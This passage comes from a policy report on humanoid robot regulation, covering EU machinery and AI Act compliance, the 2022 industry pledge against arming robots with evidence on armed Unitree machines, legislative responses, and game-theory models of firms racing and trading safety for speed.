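The firm may struggle with its technical file. It needs to know how quickly the robot can stop and how the joints behave when a motor fails, which is information in the original manufacturer's file. The Regulation gives authorities access to that file but gives customers no such right, so the firm may have to run the tests itself. If the assessment cost €20,000 (an invented figure), that would be €2,000 for each of the ten robots, or roughly half the price of a cheap humanoid. If the firm had only one robot to rent out, the assessment would cost several times more than the machine.

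The firm may also have to pay a notified body, depending on how it installs the model. If the robot's original safety controller still limits speed and stops the arms when somebody comes too close, and the new model can't override it, the firm can do the assessment itself. If the firm relies on the new model to notice people, and the model keeps learning from each event, a notified body must do the assessment. If the model notices people but no longer learns, it is a frozen network, and whether the firm needs a notified body is unsettled.

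### What a harmonised standard does

The EU's safety requirements are deliberately general. A machine must be "stable enough" and its emergency stop must act "as quickly as possible", but the law gives no figures for either. Those are in technical standards from European standards organizations such as CEN and CENELEC. A technical standard becomes a harmonised standard when the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities must then presume that a machine built to that standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

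Harmonised standards are voluntary. A builder can choose another solution and explain in the technical file why it is safe enough, but must then justify every choice instead of pointing to the standard's tests and limits. This matters most to small companies, which make up about 98 percent of the machinery sector according to the recitals. Few of them could afford to research how hard a robot arm can press on a human hand without injuring it.

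The presumption can also be incomplete. The European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), draft minutes from April, records a dispute over ISO 12100, the international standard for assessing the risks of machines. The standard's draft revision would allow alternatives where fixed or interlocking guards are impractical. France argued that this conflicts with the Regulation's requirement for physical barriers. If the Commission agrees with such an objection, it can restrict or withhold the presumption. The outcome matters for humanoids because robots meant to work among people cannot be fenced off.

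In January 2025, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards under the new Regulation, in its *Annexes to the Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025). About 800 harmonised standards existed under the old directive. By April 2026, experts had nearly finished checking some 670 existing standards against the new requirements, but the Commission had not yet published its first list, and gaps remained for AI and for protection against software tampering. CEN and CENELEC aimed to publish EN 50742, a standard on tampering, in October 2026. Many industry groups wanted the tampering requirements postponed, but the Commission told them it did not expect a delay.

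### Robots that fall when the power goes off

An ordinary industrial robot becomes safer when someone cuts its power, because brakes lock the arm in place. A humanoid keeps its balance by constantly adjusting its motors, so without power it collapses. A 70 kg robot whose centre of mass is 0.9 metres above the floor can release up to about 600 joules as it falls, roughly the energy of a 6 kg bowling ball dropped from ten metres. If a worker presses the emergency stop because the robot is leaning over a colleague, the robot may land on that colleague.

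The Regulation also allows a different kind of stop. An emergency stop must not create additional risks, and where necessary it must trigger "safeguard movements", so a humanoid could kneel or sit down before switching off. But kneeling takes working motors, sensors and balance software, and a fault in one of these may be the reason somebody pressed the button. A designer has to decide when the robot can still lower itself safely and when it should drop at once, and then prove that the robot responds correctly in each case. Engineers would like a standard for this kind of problem.

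ISO, the international standards organization, is writing a safety standard for robots that move on the ground and actively control their own balance, on legs, wheels or anything else, with or without arms. The standard, ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, is still a committee draft, so the experts responsible are reviewing the text and could change it considerably.

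None of the existing standards fits these machines. The proposal for the new one, published by the British standards body BSI, explains why:

| Standard | Subject | Why it doesn't cover an industrial humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-1 and -2 | Industrial robots | Leaves out the risks of moving around |
| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless industrial trucks | Excludes self-balancing machines |
| ISO 13482 | Personal care robots | Does not apply to industrial workplaces |

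Another standard, being prepared for industrial mobile robots in general, won't fill the gap either, because ISO has excluded self-balancing robots from it.

Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* reports that work on the humanoid standard began in July 2025 and should take three years. Novanta sells robot components and has people in the working group. If the group keeps to its schedule, ISO will publish the standard around mid-2028, about 18 months after the Machinery Regulation takes effect. Work on a European version began in January 2026, according to the German standards body DIN. The Commission would still have to publish a reference to the European version before anyone could rely on the presumption.

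The finished standard will also be limited to industrial environments, which the related draft for mobile robots defines as workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. DIN lists further exclusions, such as extreme climates, explosive atmospheres, climbing vertical surfaces and handling dangerous loads like molten metal. The standard would cover a humanoid in a car factory but not the drinks-serving robots at a conference.

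Those robots fall under ISO 13482. The 2014 edition covers personal care robots, and the revision extends it to service robots for private and commercial use outside industry and medicine. CEN's *Robotics* (2024), a catalogue entry for the draft, shows that the public comment period closed in November 2024. It gives 22 March 2026 as the publication date but still lists the standard as unpublished. A company that uses the same humanoids to stack boxes and greet hotel guests would need to work with both standards.

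### Building without a published standard

From January 2027, humanoids in Europe must be safe whether or not ISO has finished its work on a standard. California's ban on 3D printers without gun filters, by contrast, can't take effect until a standard is written, which may never happen. Until the ISO standard is ready, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards and, to avoid liability, to take the latest science and technology into account as well.

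A humanoid builder can draw on standards for other machines, using ISO 10218 for the force of the arms, ISO 3691-4 for driving near people and ISO 13482 for contact with the public. The builder has to work out how to handle falls without help from these standards. It might measure how far the robot reaches when it topples in each direction, keep people outside that distance while the robot carries a load, and test the kneeling stop hundreds of times with a different fault each time. The technical file should record the tests and explain why the builder considers the remaining risk acceptable.

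Some requirements may be impossible to meet in full. For example, machines must be stable enough not to overturn, but no two-legged robot is certain to stay upright after a hard push. If the state of the art doesn't permit a builder to reach an objective, the Regulation requires the design to come as close to it as possible. This keeps humanoids legal, but it leaves inspectors and builders to argue about whether a design comes close enough.

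Large companies can manage this better than small ones. They employ safety engineers, and they can send people to ISO's working group, where they see the draft long before outsiders can buy a copy. The Commission is preparing a guide to the Regulation. Draft chapters already exist, and the consultancy IBF Solutions expects the guide in the last quarter of 2026. It will help small builders understand the requirements, but it won't be binding and can't replace test methods for a falling robot.

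If the standards organizations refuse a request, miss their deadline or deliver something unsuitable, and no reference to a suitable standard is expected within a reasonable time, the Commission can write "common specifications" that give the same presumption. The recitals describe this as an exceptional fallback. For humanoids, this route would probably not be much faster, since the Commission would need many of the same experts.

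A chainsaw manufacturer that has no suitable standard to follow must get an independent opinion from a notified body. A humanoid manufacturer in the same position can usually rely on its own assessment, because humanoids are not on the list. This is an odd result, since a humanoid may fall on people and engineers have understood chainsaws for decades.

The Commission can change this by adding humanoids to the list. The Regulation requires outside assessment for a category of machine that poses a serious inherent risk and meets one of several further conditions. Humanoids seem to meet two of these conditions well: a lack of harmonised standards, and uncertainty about how to assess the risks of a new technology. It is harder to show that the risk is serious. A contractor is analysing accidents for the Commission, but national figures are inconsistent and lack detail. The study concentrates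 on workplaces because the EU's database of other injuries had an incompatible structure. The Commission might therefore find it hard to tell from its own statistics if humanoids started hurting people at home.

### The AI Act's new timetable

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets strict requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, including good training data, human oversight and record-keeping. AI in products such as machines was due to meet them from August 2027. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved that date to 2 August 2028. The EU said it did this because standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the responsible authorities.

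The omnibus also means that most of the AI Act's high-risk rules will no longer apply directly to machines. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, including rules on quality management, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. These must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, builders can rely on those written for the AI Act. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, by KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety interests in standardization, describes the change for machinery as a late proposal that long remained contentious.

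Builders benefit from one set of rules and one assessment instead of two. In exchange, the Machinery Regulation will apply without the additional AI requirements for about 18 months, from January 2027 to August 2028. During that time, a robot with self-evolving behaviour must still stay within its defined task and area of movement, and people must be able to correct it at all times. If software performs its safety functions, the robot must also be able to record data on safety-related decisions and keep the data for a year. But nothing equivalent to the AI Act's rules on training data will apply to it yet.

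Even after August 2028, the new requirements may not apply to most humanoids. Under the AI Act's test for products, an AI system is high-risk only if it meets two conditions: it must be a safety component or itself a product, and the product must need an outside conformity assessment. A humanoid that its manufacturer may assess alone does not meet the second condition, however capable its AI model is. Putting humanoids on the list for compulsory outside assessment would therefore also make the AI requirements apply to them.

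### Inspectors, customs officers and online shops

Each member state enforces the Machinery Regulation through its own market surveillance authorities and sets its own penalties. When an authority has good reason to think a machine is dangerous, it evaluates the machine and can order the manufacturer, importer or distributor to correct it. If the problem isn't corrected, the authority must restrict the machine's sale or have it withdrawn or recalled. It informs the other member states, and if none of them objects within three months, they must all take suitable measures too. Authorities can also act against a machine that meets every requirement but is still dangerous, which is useful while nobody knows exactly what makes a humanoid robot safe.

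A general EU law on market surveillance, in force since 2021, also lets inspectors demand documents and access to embedded software, buy samples under a false name and take them apart. It requires someone inside the EU, such as an importer, an authorised representative or a warehouse company, to be responsible for each machine on sale, so a factory in Shenzhen cannot legally sell robots to Europeans through a website without such a party.

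Customs officers must hold goods that lack the required documents or CE mark, or that seem to present a serious risk. They release the goods unless the market surveillance authority asks them within four working days to keep holding them. Online marketplaces must verify who their traders are, and since December 2024 they have had two working days to act on an authority's order to remove a dangerous consumer product. They don't have to test the products they list, so a humanoid with a false CE mark can stay on sale until someone complains.

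The volume of trade makes these checks hard to carry out. The Commission counted about 4.6 billion parcels worth €150 or less entering the EU in 2024, or more than 12 million a day. That year, national authorities sent 4,137 alerts about dangerous products through Safety Gate, the EU's warning system, then a record. Most alerts concerned goods such as cosmetics and toys. A humanoid costs far more than €150, but its replacement motors and batteries may cost less, and inspectors must divide their time between these parts and all other goods.

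These figures don't show how many robots break the rules. One alert can concern a single item or a model that sold 100,000 units, and the number of alerts rises when authorities work harder as well as when products get worse. Even the share of tested products that fail would be misleading, because inspectors choose products they already suspect. To make a fair estimate, they would have to buy a random sample of robots and test each one. This would be expensive, because a proper test of a kneeling stop might take weeks and destroy several robots, whereas a laboratory can check a toy for a banned chemical in an afternoon.

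The Commission told its machinery experts in April that the authorities lack resources, that outdated rules fail to keep non-compliant products out, and that law-abiding European companies suffer as a result. Orgalim, an association of technology manufacturers, also says in a position paper that market surveillance is "still not working as it should" (Mondaca Gherardelli, 2026). Orgalim's members would gain from tougher checks on foreign competitors, but the Commission's assessment supports their complaint. The Commission planned to propose a reform in the third quarter of 2026, as part of a package that the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) calls the European product act.

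A digital product passport could make inspections cheaper. It is a set of product information that anyone can open by scanning a QR code, and EU law already requires one for some products, including certain batteries. A robot's passport could hold the declaration of conformity and perhaps parts of the technical file, so a customs officer could check the paperwork without writing to the manufacturer. Manufacturers worry, though, about exposing sensitive designs. Officials would see restricted information only where a specific law grants them access, and the passport would describe the robot as the manufacturer sold it, not any later changes.

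None of this is likely to affect the student in Lisbon. The market surveillance law lets inspectors enter only premises that people use for their trade or profession, which excludes a bedroom. The student imports no finished robot, lists nothing on a marketplace and has no customers who might complain. An authority would probably learn about the robot only after it hurt someone, and the missing technical file would then count against the student in court.

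## The 2022 pledge not to arm general-purpose robots

Governments wrote most of the rules described so far, but in October 2022 six robot companies tried to set a common standard themselves by promising not to arm their robots. In the preceding months people had posted videos of guns strapped to commercial legged robots, some of which explained how to do it. Crowe (2022) reports in *Open letter pledges not to weaponize robots* that some of the robots came from companies that signed.

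### What the six companies promised

The signatories were Boston Dynamics, which makes the four-legged robot Spot; Agility Robotics, which makes humanoids for warehouses; ANYbotics, a Swiss maker of four-legged inspection robots; Clearpath Robotics, a Canadian maker of wheeled research robots; Open Robotics, the organization behind the software framework ROS; and Unitree. Their open letter, which is online as ANYbotics' *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized*, contains four promises:

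- They will not weaponize their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software they develop for advanced robotics.
- They will not support others who do so.
- They will carefully review what customers intend to do with the robots, "when possible".
- They will explore technical features that could reduce the risk.

The letter does not define "weaponize". It appoints no inspector, requires no reports, sets no penalty, and has no procedure for expelling a signatory that breaks the pledge.

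The companies added that they were not objecting to existing technologies that governments use to defend themselves and uphold their laws. This statement covers only technologies that governments already had, and the promises about the companies' own robots contain no exception for government customers, including armies. In a statement about the letter, Boston Dynamics (2022) said it would keep working with police and military agencies on tasks such as inspecting unexploded bombs. A signatory can therefore sell an unarmed robot to an army but can't help soldiers fit a rifle to it.

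The words "general-purpose" leave a bigger gap. A company could design a separate model for combat and argue that the letter never covered it.

### Rifles on Unitree robots

Unitree's signature mattered most because by 2023 the company was selling more than 60 percent of the world's four-legged robots (Sun, 2026, *The Hidden System Turning Chinese Tech Companies into Military Suppliers*). Its robot dogs were also cheap, starting below $3,000, compared with $75,000 for Spot, according to 2025 figures from Kharon, a firm that researches security and sanctions risks.

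Chinese military footage leaves little doubt that soldiers have armed these robots. CNN (2024) describes a state television video of a joint exercise with Cambodia in May 2024, in which a remote-controlled robot dog with an automatic rifle leads infantry into a simulated building. AOL's *Meet the Chinese army’s latest weapon* reports that Unitree's name is clearly visible on the machine. Martina's August 2026 Reuters report identifies a robot that fired an assault rifle on Chinese state television as a modified Unitree B1.

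Other examples followed. Kharon found a Chinese military video from April 2025 in which a robot with a rifle on its back hits a target. A close-up shows the logo of Unitree's Go2. That July, two Unitree robot dogs, one carrying a rifle and the other a rocket launcher, took part in a military training exercise at a vocational college in Chongqing. *China's newest robotic wolf climbs rocks, and carries heavy loads* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that an armed version of Unitree's AS2-W appeared in joint drills in or near Mongolia in the summer of 2026. All of this footage comes from exercises and demonstrations, and Martina notes that armies don't yet widely use walking robots in battle.

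Unitree has consistently replied that it makes civilian robots and can't control what happens to them. In August 2022, before Unitree signed the pledge, a robot that looked like its Go1 appeared with a rocket launcher at an arms fair in Moscow. South China Morning Post's *Chinese robotic dog maker Unitree distances itself from Russian report* (2022) reports that the company could not trace the machine and blamed resellers. After the exercise with Cambodia, a Unitree manager told Sky News (2024), "We can't control how buyers use the dog after they buy it", but added that the company was thinking about how to prohibit military use. In August 2025 Unitree stated that third parties had made all the military modifications, according to Sun.

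An armed robot does not prove that its maker helped to arm it, because an army can get a robot from a reseller or a university without the manufacturer's knowledge. In 2023 US Marines attached a rocket launcher to a Unitree Go1 in an exercise, and nobody suggests that Unitree was supporting them. Kharon could not establish how the Chinese military got the robots shown in its videos.

The evidence is worse for Unitree on the third promise, to review what customers intend to do with the robots. Nearly 30 Chinese universities bought its products over about five years. Kharon checked procurement records and found that at least eight of Unitree's university customers held licences for classified defence work and at least five were on American or Canadian export control lists. One of them, North University of China, stated in documents from December 2022, two months after Unitree signed the letter,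 that its purchase was for "weapon science and technology". Even asking customers what the robots were for, or looking up their names on public lists, should have raised questions about some of these sales.

Unitree's terms of use are also weaker than its pledge. Buyers of Unitree robot dogs promise not to use them for weapons of mass destruction or for "military purposes that jeopardize national security and interests". The terms don't specify which nation, so a Chinese officer could reasonably conclude that arming the robot serves the national interest and is therefore allowed.

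Unitree has probably not fitted weapons to its own robots, but it is hard to believe that it reviewed its customers carefully. There is no proof that it knowingly supported those who armed its robots, and there may never be. A researcher at the RAND Corporation told Kharon that, under Chinese rules introduced in March 2025, Unitree could not legally disclose what it knew about the military's use of its robots. Refusing customers would be awkward for a company that depends on universities and receives state support. Research and education brought in 73.6 percent of its humanoid revenue in the first nine months of 2025, according to Sun.

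The footage has done Unitree little harm with customers or investors. It sold more than 18,000 four-legged robots and 5,500 humanoids in 2025, and Martina reports a valuation of about $9 billion just before its shares began trading in August 2026. The US government has penalised Unitree, but not for breaking the pledge. The Pentagon put the company on its list of Chinese military companies in February 2026, though only briefly according to a second investigation by Kharon, and added it again in June. The listing restricts future purchases by the US military. The Pentagon based it on Unitree's contribution to China's defence industry, so it could also have listed a Chinese company with similar state links that had never signed the pledge.

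### Sellers outside the pledge

Buyers who want a military robot can also buy from a company that never signed. The American firm Ghost Robotics has shipped about 1,000 of its Vision 60 robot dogs, mostly to military and government customers, who use them for surveillance and search. The robots start at about $165,000 each. The company has also exhibited one with a long-range weapon, according to NewsX. A South Korean defence company bought 60 percent of Ghost Robotics in 2024.

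*China's War Wolves* (Singleton, Burnham and colleagues, 2026) names several more Chinese companies that develop four-legged robots for military tasks. A subsidiary of a large state-owned arms group makes the "Robot Wolf", which can carry small missiles and grenade launchers. State television showed a new version in March 2026 and said it could identify and aim at targets by itself, while a person decides whether to strike. Kharon traced a link between Unitree and the Wolf's maker through a third company that works with both, but the joint product it found was a firefighting robot, which is weak evidence that Unitree helped with the Wolf.

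Companies continue to introduce robots for military and police use without breaking the 2022 pledge. OECD's *AI-Powered Military Robots Unveiled at Defense Expo in China* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards, describes robots called "Machine Mastiff" that can carry lethal weapons and operate in groups. Another entry, OECD's *China Showcases AI-Powered Humanoid Robots for Security and Policing* (2026), describes humanoids for riot control and military use shown at a conference in Beijing.

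When several companies sell robots, even careful ones can't do much to stop a persistent buyer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten companies sell a suitable robot and each turns away buyers with violent plans nine times out of ten. All ten would refuse the same buyer about 35 percent of the time (0.9^10), so the buyer would get a robot in the other 65 percent of cases. If one of the ten doesn't check at all, the buyer only has to find that company. Someone whom Boston Dynamics turned away in 2025 could have bought a robot elsewhere for about $70,000 less.

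A builder who can't find a willing seller can buy the parts. Ben Katz, an engineer who helped develop a small four-legged robot at MIT, published the details of its motor units in a thesis. Katz told Martina that within six months Chinese companies were making copies that anyone could order on AliExpress.

### Sales contracts and remote shutdown

A signatory can write its promise into its contract with each customer. The December 2025 version of Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2020) prohibits customers from intentionally using the robot as a weapon, to enable any weapon, or to harm or intimidate a person or animal. A customer who does so loses the warranty and the software licence. The contract caps each side's liability for most breaches but not for this one, so in principle Boston Dynamics could sue for a large sum. American police forces must also publish a policy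 on how they will use Spot, including on weapons, before they receive their first one.

These terms are much stricter than Unitree's, and they probably work well on police forces and large companies, which have lawyers and want repairs. But they bind only those who agree to them, and someone who buys a used Spot from a bankrupt factory has made no agreement with Boston Dynamics. The software licence isn't transferable, so the new owner may have no right to run the robot's software, but Boston Dynamics has to discover the resale before it can object. A customer who expects a refusal can also buy from a company with weaker terms.

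As a second sanction, the contract lets Boston Dynamics disable some or all of Spot's functions if a customer uses it as a weapon. For a robot that depends on the maker's closed software, this could be more effective than a lawsuit, because it would take effect at once and could also work against a second-hand owner. But Boston Dynamics would have to learn of the misuse and get a command to the robot, which an owner can block by keeping the robot offline. The command would also fail if the owner replaced the control software, as any builder of an open robot can.

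Remote shutdown also creates a security risk, because an attacker may be able to use the same channel. In March 2025 Unitree reset the administrator password on some Go1 robots and closed a cloud service over security concerns, according to a timeline in Caixin Global's *Chinese Robot Startup Unitree Gears Up for Market Debut* (2025). Armies have a particular reason to avoid robots that a company can shut down, and they can afford to have the shutdown function removed. Unitree could also hardly expect to stay in business if it disabled a Chinese military robot.

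### AI services and licences that forbid harmful uses

The company that supplies a robot's AI model can refuse service too. In January 2025 OpenAI cut off a developer who had connected one of its models to a motorized rifle mount and posted videos of it. OpenAI said it had identified the violation itself and told the developer to stop. OpenAI could do this because the model ran on its own servers. Closing an account is quicker than suing and works on hobbyists as well as companies.

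The effect of cutting off access depends on how hard the model is to replace, and a developer who loses access can switch to an open-weights model. Cutting off the developer still removed the most convenient option and showed others that OpenAI was watching. But the developer had advertised the project in public videos, and a more secretive user would have been harder to spot. A provider can also change its rules. In January 2024, for example, OpenAI removed a general ban on military use from its policies but kept a narrower ban on developing weapons.

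Developers can put restrictions in the licence for software that people run themselves. Diana Cooper, a lawyer, proposed this for open robots in a chapter of *Robot Law* (2016). Her "sufficiently and selectively open" licence would let people study, modify and share a robot's software and hardware designs, but would forbid certain harmful uses and require everyone who passed on the design to pass on the restrictions too. She was partly answering Calo's worry about liability, because a manufacturer that had forbidden a dangerous modification would be in a better position if somebody made it anyway.

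With such a licence, comma.ai could have demanded that websites remove forks that broke its terms, and companies wary of lawsuits would have avoided those forks. The threat of a lawsuit does much less to deter someone who works in private or lives where the developer can't afford to sue. Hardware is even harder to cover, because copyright generally protects design files but not the working machine built from them.

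This problem has already arisen with AI models. Meta's terms for its Llama models prohibited military use. In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at a military academy, had adapted an early Llama model for military purposes. Meta said this use was unauthorized, but it could not take the model back.

A restrictive licence also has to compete with permissive ones. The widely used Open Source Definition excludes licences that restrict use in particular fields, so many programmers would not regard Cooper's licence as open source, and some would choose another project. In the pledge, Open Robotics promised not to support the arming of robots, but the licence for ROS 2 lets anyone use the software for any purpose, including in an armed robot. If Open Robotics changed the licence, existing copies would keep the old terms, and somebody could maintain a fork of the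 last permissive version.

### The Massachusetts bill

The signatories had asked governments to help them prohibit misuse. In September 2023, less than a year after the letter, legislators introduced a bill in Massachusetts, where Boston Dynamics has its headquarters. The bill would ban the manufacture, sale, use or operation of a robot or drone with a mounted weapon, according to *Responsible Robotics Act* (2024), a fact sheet from the ACLU of Massachusetts, a civil liberties group that supported the bill. It would exempt the US Department of Defense, its contractors, and companies with a waiver to test ways of preventing weaponization. Bomb squads could still use robots to disable explosives.

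The bill did not become law in that session, and its sponsors filed it again in 2025. A new draft replaced it in October 2025, according to Plural Policy's *An Act to ensure the responsible use of advanced robotic technologies* (2025). House leaders scheduled a vote for 20 May 2026. Hoodline's *Beacon Hill Moves To Pull The Plug On Armed Robots* (2026) describes a draft that covers guns, explosives and chemical irritants and includes criminal penalties and civil liability. According to the article, supporters call the draft the first outright ban of its kind in the United States. The draft would also need approval from the state Senate and the governor to become law.

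This draft would reach people whom most product rules miss. It would cover anyone who modifies or possesses an armed robot, so it would apply equally to a hobbyist who builds one in a garage and a company that sells them, regardless of where the builder got the robot or which AI model it runs. Police would not have to take the robot apart to look for a missing safeguard, because a gun on its back is visible.

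The ban would do little to limit supply, though. Shops could still sell unarmed robots, and a buyer could attach a separately bought gun at home, where the police would be unlikely to see it. A person planning a murder already risks life in prison, so an extra penalty for using a robot would not deter them much. The ban would be more useful against people who arm robots for fun or for an audience, like those in the 2022 videos. It would also let the police seize an armed robot before anyone got hurt. Builders in states without such a law could still arm robots.

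### Are voluntary pledges worth having?

The best argument for the pledge is that it created a public norm quickly. Six companies on three continents agreed on a rule that no government had written. Journalists and researchers now quote the pledge whenever a Unitree robot appears with a rifle, and the company has to explain itself each time. Because of the pledge, critics can accuse Unitree of breaking its word, not just of making unwise sales. The pledge also gives salespeople at the other five companies a convenient reason to turn down lucrative but doubtful orders.

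The pledge has also helped the case for a law, because legislators are more likely to ban something when leading manufacturers have already said they can do without it. Boston Dynamics publicly supports the Massachusetts bill, and one of its lawyers testified for it alongside two industry associations, according to The Robot Report. The signatories themselves wrote that their commitment alone could not fully address the risks.

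Critics can reply that most of the companies gave up very little by making the pledge. A maker of warehouse robots loses few sales by refusing to arm them, and the letter gives public trust in robots as one of its reasons. The Massachusetts bill would put duties on hobbyists and rivals while requiring almost nothing new of Boston Dynamics. The pledge still has some value, because companies keep promises that suit them. But it is weakest where it matters most, for a manufacturer whose own government wants armed robots. Sun argues that state support and sales to universities were enough to bring Unitree's robots to the military without the company having to seek it out.

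The letter's signatories could easily have committed to more. They could have published how many customers they turned away each year, let an outside auditor check a sample of sales, and agreed to remove any company that refused. These steps would have shown whether Unitree was unable to control its buyers or had not tried, though they would not have stopped the Chinese military from getting robot dogs.

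### UN talks on autonomous weapons

Since 2014, governments have met in Geneva under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons to discuss a related but narrower problem, weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. In 2023 the convention's members told a group of experts to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to a review conference in November 2026. Members decide by consensus, so one country can block a treaty that most others want. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for a UN General Assembly resolution calling for further talks on these weapons, and three, including Russia, voted against. Even a binding treaty might not cover the robots in this section. A soldier steered the rifle-carrying dog in the 2024 exercise by remote control, and the makers of the Robot Wolf leave the final decision to a person. A treaty would also bind governments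 rather than companies or hobbyists, so each country would still need its own law against arming a robot at home.

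## Models of builders who can gain by skipping safety

A robot company that refuses to sell to an army may lose the order to a rival. The condition for compliance given earlier does not include rivals, but they can be modeled with game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Most models of this kind of rivalry describe companies racing to build powerful AI, and only some of their conclusions apply to robots.

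### A race with one winner

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Only the winner's safety matters, because the winning project either succeeds or causes a disaster for everyone. The model needs these quantities:

- n is the number of teams.
- Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. A high µ means that skill matters more than cutting corners.
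- s is the safety level a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. At 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is s, its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's works, and 0 after a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can gain by changing only its own safety level.

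The simplest case is the one in which nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount d, its chance of winning rises by d/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − s(1 − e), or s × e, so the team gains d × s × e/µ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added d to the risk of disaster, which costs it d/n. The gain and the cost balance when

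s = µ / (e × n)

or at s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams, full enmity (e = 1) and µ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and half of all races end in disaster. With five teams the level drops to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80 percent. A team that will probably lose anyway has less reason to keep its own project safe.

A team that knows only its own capability takes fewer precautions the weaker it is. If all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader sets its safety level to its lead over the runner-up divided by e, the level of enmity between teams, up to a maximum of 1. With full enmity (e = 1) and a lead of 0.3, the leader's safety level is 0.3, because at any higher level the runner-up would gain by taking enough risk to overtake.

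Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the overall risk of disaster. These figures come from the paper's formulas with e = 1:

| What teams know | 2 teams, µ = 2 | 5 teams, µ = 2 | 2 teams, µ = 10 | 5 teams, µ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% | 9.7% | 22% |

In the top and bottom rows, adding teams raises the risk or leaves it at zero. But in the middle row, where teams know only their own capability, five teams are safer than two when skill matters a lot, because only weak teams cut corners and the best of five is rarely weak.

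The risk when teams know nobody's capability, including their own, is never higher than when they know only their own or everyone's. But when enmity and µ are both low, the risk can be lower if teams know everyone's capability than if they know only their own. With two teams and both values at 0.5, the risk is 50 percent if teams know nobody's capability, 78 percent if they know only their own, and 67 percent if they know everyone's.

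*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) supports the result on the number of builders, using a different model. In it, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. If the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect winning to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in an account by UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well try to win.

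### When rivals can react to each other

Armstrong's teams choose their safety level only once, so, as *Racing to Ruin* (2026) points out, questions about watching rivals and coordinating over time don't arise. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) studies two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment. A safety threshold, such as the state of safety research, rises at a steady rate. Once the more advanced firm passes it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

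If the two firms are level with each other and with the threshold, keeping pace with safety is at least as profitable for them as racing forever when

h ≥ (1 − g) × k

where h is the yearly risk from racing, averaged in a particular way, g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed, and k is the yearly growth in profits when both race. If safety moves at half of top speed and racing raises profits by 10 percent a year, a yearly risk above 5 percent makes restraint the better joint choice.

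That doesn't guarantee restraint. In the main results, racing is the stable pattern when the risk is low and pacing when it is high. At intermediate risk, both are stable, so firms may race because each expects the other to.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes restraint harder, because a firm that can hide its progress for a while can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. In their model, firms interact repeatedly, so each can respond if its rival speeds up, but this threat deters the rival only if it expects to be noticed in time. The result is compatible with that of Armstrong and colleagues, whose model has teams choose only once. In that case, learning that a rival is close can only tempt a team to cut corners.

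### Developers who copy whoever earns more

In the models so far, each team works out its best choice. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, make the more modest assumption that developers copy others who are doing better. They use evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread through a population. Each developer occasionally compares its earnings with another's, and the further ahead the other is, the more likely the developer is to switch to the other's strategy. Sometimes a developer also tries a strategy at random.

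Pairs of developers race over many rounds for a large prize. Acting safely costs money and takes longer. An unsafe developer moves v times as fast, but with probability r it suffers a setback and loses everything it has gained. In one of the paper's main examples the prize is 10,000, the race lasts 100 rounds at safe speed, and v is 1.5. Leaving out the small income that developers earn along the way, a developer's average earnings per round are:

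| Developer and rival | r = 0.2 | r = 0.6 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Developer unsafe, rival safe | 120 | 60 | 15 |
| Developer safe, rival unsafe | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both unsafe | 60 | 30 | 7.5 |

At r = 0.6, a developer earns more by being unsafe whatever its rival does, yet both would earn more if both were safe (50 each instead of 30). At r = 0.9, safety spreads by itself. In a population split evenly between the two strategies, a safe developer averages 25 and an unsafe one about 11. At r = 0.2, two unsafe developers earn more than two safe ones.

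For any speed v, the boundaries are 1 − 1/v and 1 − 1/(3v), or 0.33 and 0.78 in this example. Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone, and recommend restraining unsafe conduct only there. Above it, developers already choose safety. Below it, in what they call the innovation zone, forcing everyone to be safe would reduce average earnings, from 60 to 50 in the example. With more than two developers in a race, the dilemma zone grows and the zone of voluntary safety disappears, because a larger group is more likely to contain one unsafe developer, who then wins.

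But the model's measure of what is good for everybody includes only the developers' own earnings. Han and colleagues found the same boundaries in a version where a setback also hurts other participants, but that version still leaves out harm to outsiders, such as a pedestrian hit by a falling robot. If each unsafe developer at r = 0.2 caused outsiders more than 10 units of harm per round, the advantage of unsafe conduct would vanish, and regulation would help in the innovation zone too.

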